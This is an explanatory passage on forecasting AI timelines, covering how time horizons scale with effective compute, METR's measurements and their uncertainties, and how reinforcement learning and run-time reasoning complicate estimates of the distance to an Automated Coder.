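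Forecasters also disagree about whether each doubling of the time horizon takes less effective compute than the one before. An AI that outperforms people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, which suggests that the trend must eventually bend upwards. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) warns that changing the assumed rate at which doublings get easier can move the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049, and suggests that the time horizon is too poorly defined to settle what that rate should be.

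By August, Lifland and colleagues were describing these as "huge weaknesses" and had added two other ways to set the requirement, one based on revenue and the other on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. In a simplified version, Kokotajlo puts current uplift at 2, assumes the excess over 1 doubles every five months, and expects an Automated Coder at an uplift of 20. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028. All three methods gave similar dates, which is mildly reassuring, although the same people chose the inputs to all of them.

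Three months later, new evidence suggested that AI was speeding up research more than the model had forecast. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) interpreted this as a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI. Even the most aggressive of their August forecasts had given less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November. When they kept only the simulations that matched it, the median date for an AI that could replace a company's human researchers was February 2027. They hadn't settled why the model was wrong, but a better reference point alone wouldn't have shown how strongly AI would speed up research.

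### Time horizon as a function of compute

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker worked out what would happen to the time horizon if compute grew more slowly. They assume that the horizon Y depends only on effective compute, the product of the algorithmic multiplier A and training compute C:

Y = F(A × C)

They also assume that algorithms improve through experiments, which use an amount of compute E:

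dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

A larger β means that new ideas more quickly become harder to find as algorithms improve, and λ sets the return to extra experiments. Research labour doesn't appear in the equation, which rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI researchers keep accelerating progress without more compute.

If E grows steadily, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times that of E. If training compute and experimental compute both grow at rate g, then

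growth rate of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g

Here γ is the percentage rise in the horizon from a 1% rise in effective compute. Between 2019 and 2025, the horizon and compute both grew at roughly constant rates, so γ must have been constant too. Halving the growth of compute would therefore halve the growth of the horizon.

The theory predicts that the logarithm of the horizon rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute for models that share the same algorithms. Whitfill and his co-authors tested this on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, inferring most of the horizons from other benchmarks. After they adjusted for the balance between model size and data, a single slope of about 0.45 explained 95% of the variation within the families. The lines cover about 4 OOM of compute but flatten somewhat at the highest compute levels, and the team doesn't consider evidence from two families decisive.

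The forecast uses OpenAI's own projection of its spending, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. A one-month horizon at 50% reliability then arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80% reliability it arrives seven years later than the simple trend implies. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the growth they need falls in the slow period. If the flattening is real, the delays are longer, and a one-week horizon at 50% reliability is delayed by seven years instead of two.

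None of this requires a base year, because changing the year doesn't change the slope. The framework also gives a rate of algorithmic progress, about 3.5-fold a year, which includes gains from both pretraining and post-training. This is apparently the estimate that Epoch AI's review rounds to threefold.

The assumption about research labour makes only a small difference if labour means human staff. When the team added staff growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth reduced horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. AI labour is a bigger challenge to the assumption. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that Anthropic's roughly twofold speed-up rules out the strongest claims that compute is the bottleneck, although compute could still become one later.

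#### Turning a horizon into a distance

A slope of 0.454, the more exact value, means that each OOM of effective compute multiplies the horizon by 2.8. The distance from a model with horizon Y₀ to a required horizon Y₁ is therefore

N = log10(Y₁ / Y₀) / 0.454

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours. An Automated Coder that needed a horizon of one working year (2,000 hours) would be 4.9 OOM above Opus 4.6. By the same slope, Kokotajlo's April revision from three years to one lowers his requirement by about 1 OOM.

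Recent growth in the time horizon casts doubt on the slope. METR's original doubling time of seven months implies that effective compute grew about 14-fold a year, reasonably close to the 10.7-fold that Astral Codex Ten reports. But by April 2026 the horizon was growing faster, and Kokotajlo and colleagues put the doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months. With a four-month doubling time and the same slope, effective compute would have to grow almost 100-fold a year. If physical compute grew fourfold, algorithms would have to improve about 24-fold, well above Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold.

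A steeper slope seems a more likely explanation. Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 came out before most developers turned to reasoning models, and reinforcement learning may have lengthened horizons more than the same increase in effective compute would have in those older families. If so, 4.9 OOM is too high.

### When the model's compute is secret

People can use a model as a reference even if its developer hasn't disclosed its training compute, P. But without P they can't convert the distance into FLOP or estimate when anyone could afford the run. If Opus 4.6 was among the Claude models that took no more than 10^26 FLOP, a requirement 4.9 OOM above it would be at most 8 × 10^30 FLOP with Opus 4.6's methods, and could be several times lower. Any error in P changes the converted requirement by the same factor.

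Access to the company doesn't necessarily solve this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to keep confidential information from helping other developers.

An open-weight model such as Llama 3.1 405B is a safer reference for conversions because Crox could estimate its training compute much more easily. But the model dates from 2024, so the conversion has to account for everything developers have learned since then, and the forecaster has to rely more heavily on a rate of algorithmic progress.

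### Reinforcement learning and reasoning

"Ten times the compute of model X" has a clear meaning if pretraining used nearly all of X's compute, but is less clear if X also had a lot of reinforcement learning. Suppose pretraining took 90% of the compute and reinforcement learning took 10%. A developer who increases only the reinforcement learning tenfold uses 1.9 times as much compute in total, and may gain far more capability than from a 1.9-fold increase in both stages. Once reinforcement learning takes most of the compute, another tenfold increase in it multiplies the total by almost ten, so a distance estimated from the early gains could be too short.

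When models can reason at run time, the distance between them depends on the task. In METR's tests, GPT-4o's time horizon levels off at about ten minutes no matter how many tokens it uses, while GPT-5's reaches more than two hours. At the ten-minute level, GPT-5 was if anything slightly more expensive to run. Extra reasoning can therefore make up for some of the difference in training on short tasks, but no practical amount would let GPT-4o match GPT-5 on two-hour tasks.

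A single effective-compute figure does not show this. The AI Futures Model puts GPT-5 about 4 orders of magnitude (OOM) above GPT-4, but growth of 10.7-fold a year would account for only 2.5 OOM over the nearly two and a half years between them. A requirement stated relative to a named model should therefore specify the kind of task as well as the limit on reasoning.

### Measuring models at the frontier

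The latest model would be the best reference because it leaves the shortest distance to extrapolate, but the latest models are also the hardest to measure. Opus 4.6 nearly saturated METR's tasks, and Cotra gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for its horizon. With the slope of 0.454, that interval puts a one-year horizon 3.3 to 5.7 OOM above the model, not counting uncertainty in the slope.

The human times are uncertain as well. When METR (2026) updated its benchmark in January, it had measured how long people take on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran METR's analysis with this kind of uncertainty included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error as large as the differences between people would shift the horizons by a factor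 of 2.3 in either direction. At the same slope, that is 0.8 OOM of effective compute. METR's data therefore give better evidence about how fast the horizon grows than about how far a particular model is from a fixed target.

The time a task takes humans may not be an even scale of its difficulty for AI either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) fits a flexible curve to data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. In this fit, difficulty for AI barely rises between two and 30 minutes of human time, then rises almost linearly with the logarithm of time. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A slope fitted across both ranges could understate the remaining distance.

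Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November update, that the capabilities that matter for AI research are improving rapidly but getting harder to measure. The update added much longer tasks and some that need more judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the evaluations designed by AI models useful, and that the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An Automated Coder might not need that kind of judgement, but AGI, which can do essentially all cognitive tasks, would. A distance based on software horizons is therefore more likely to be too short for AGI than for an Automated Coder.
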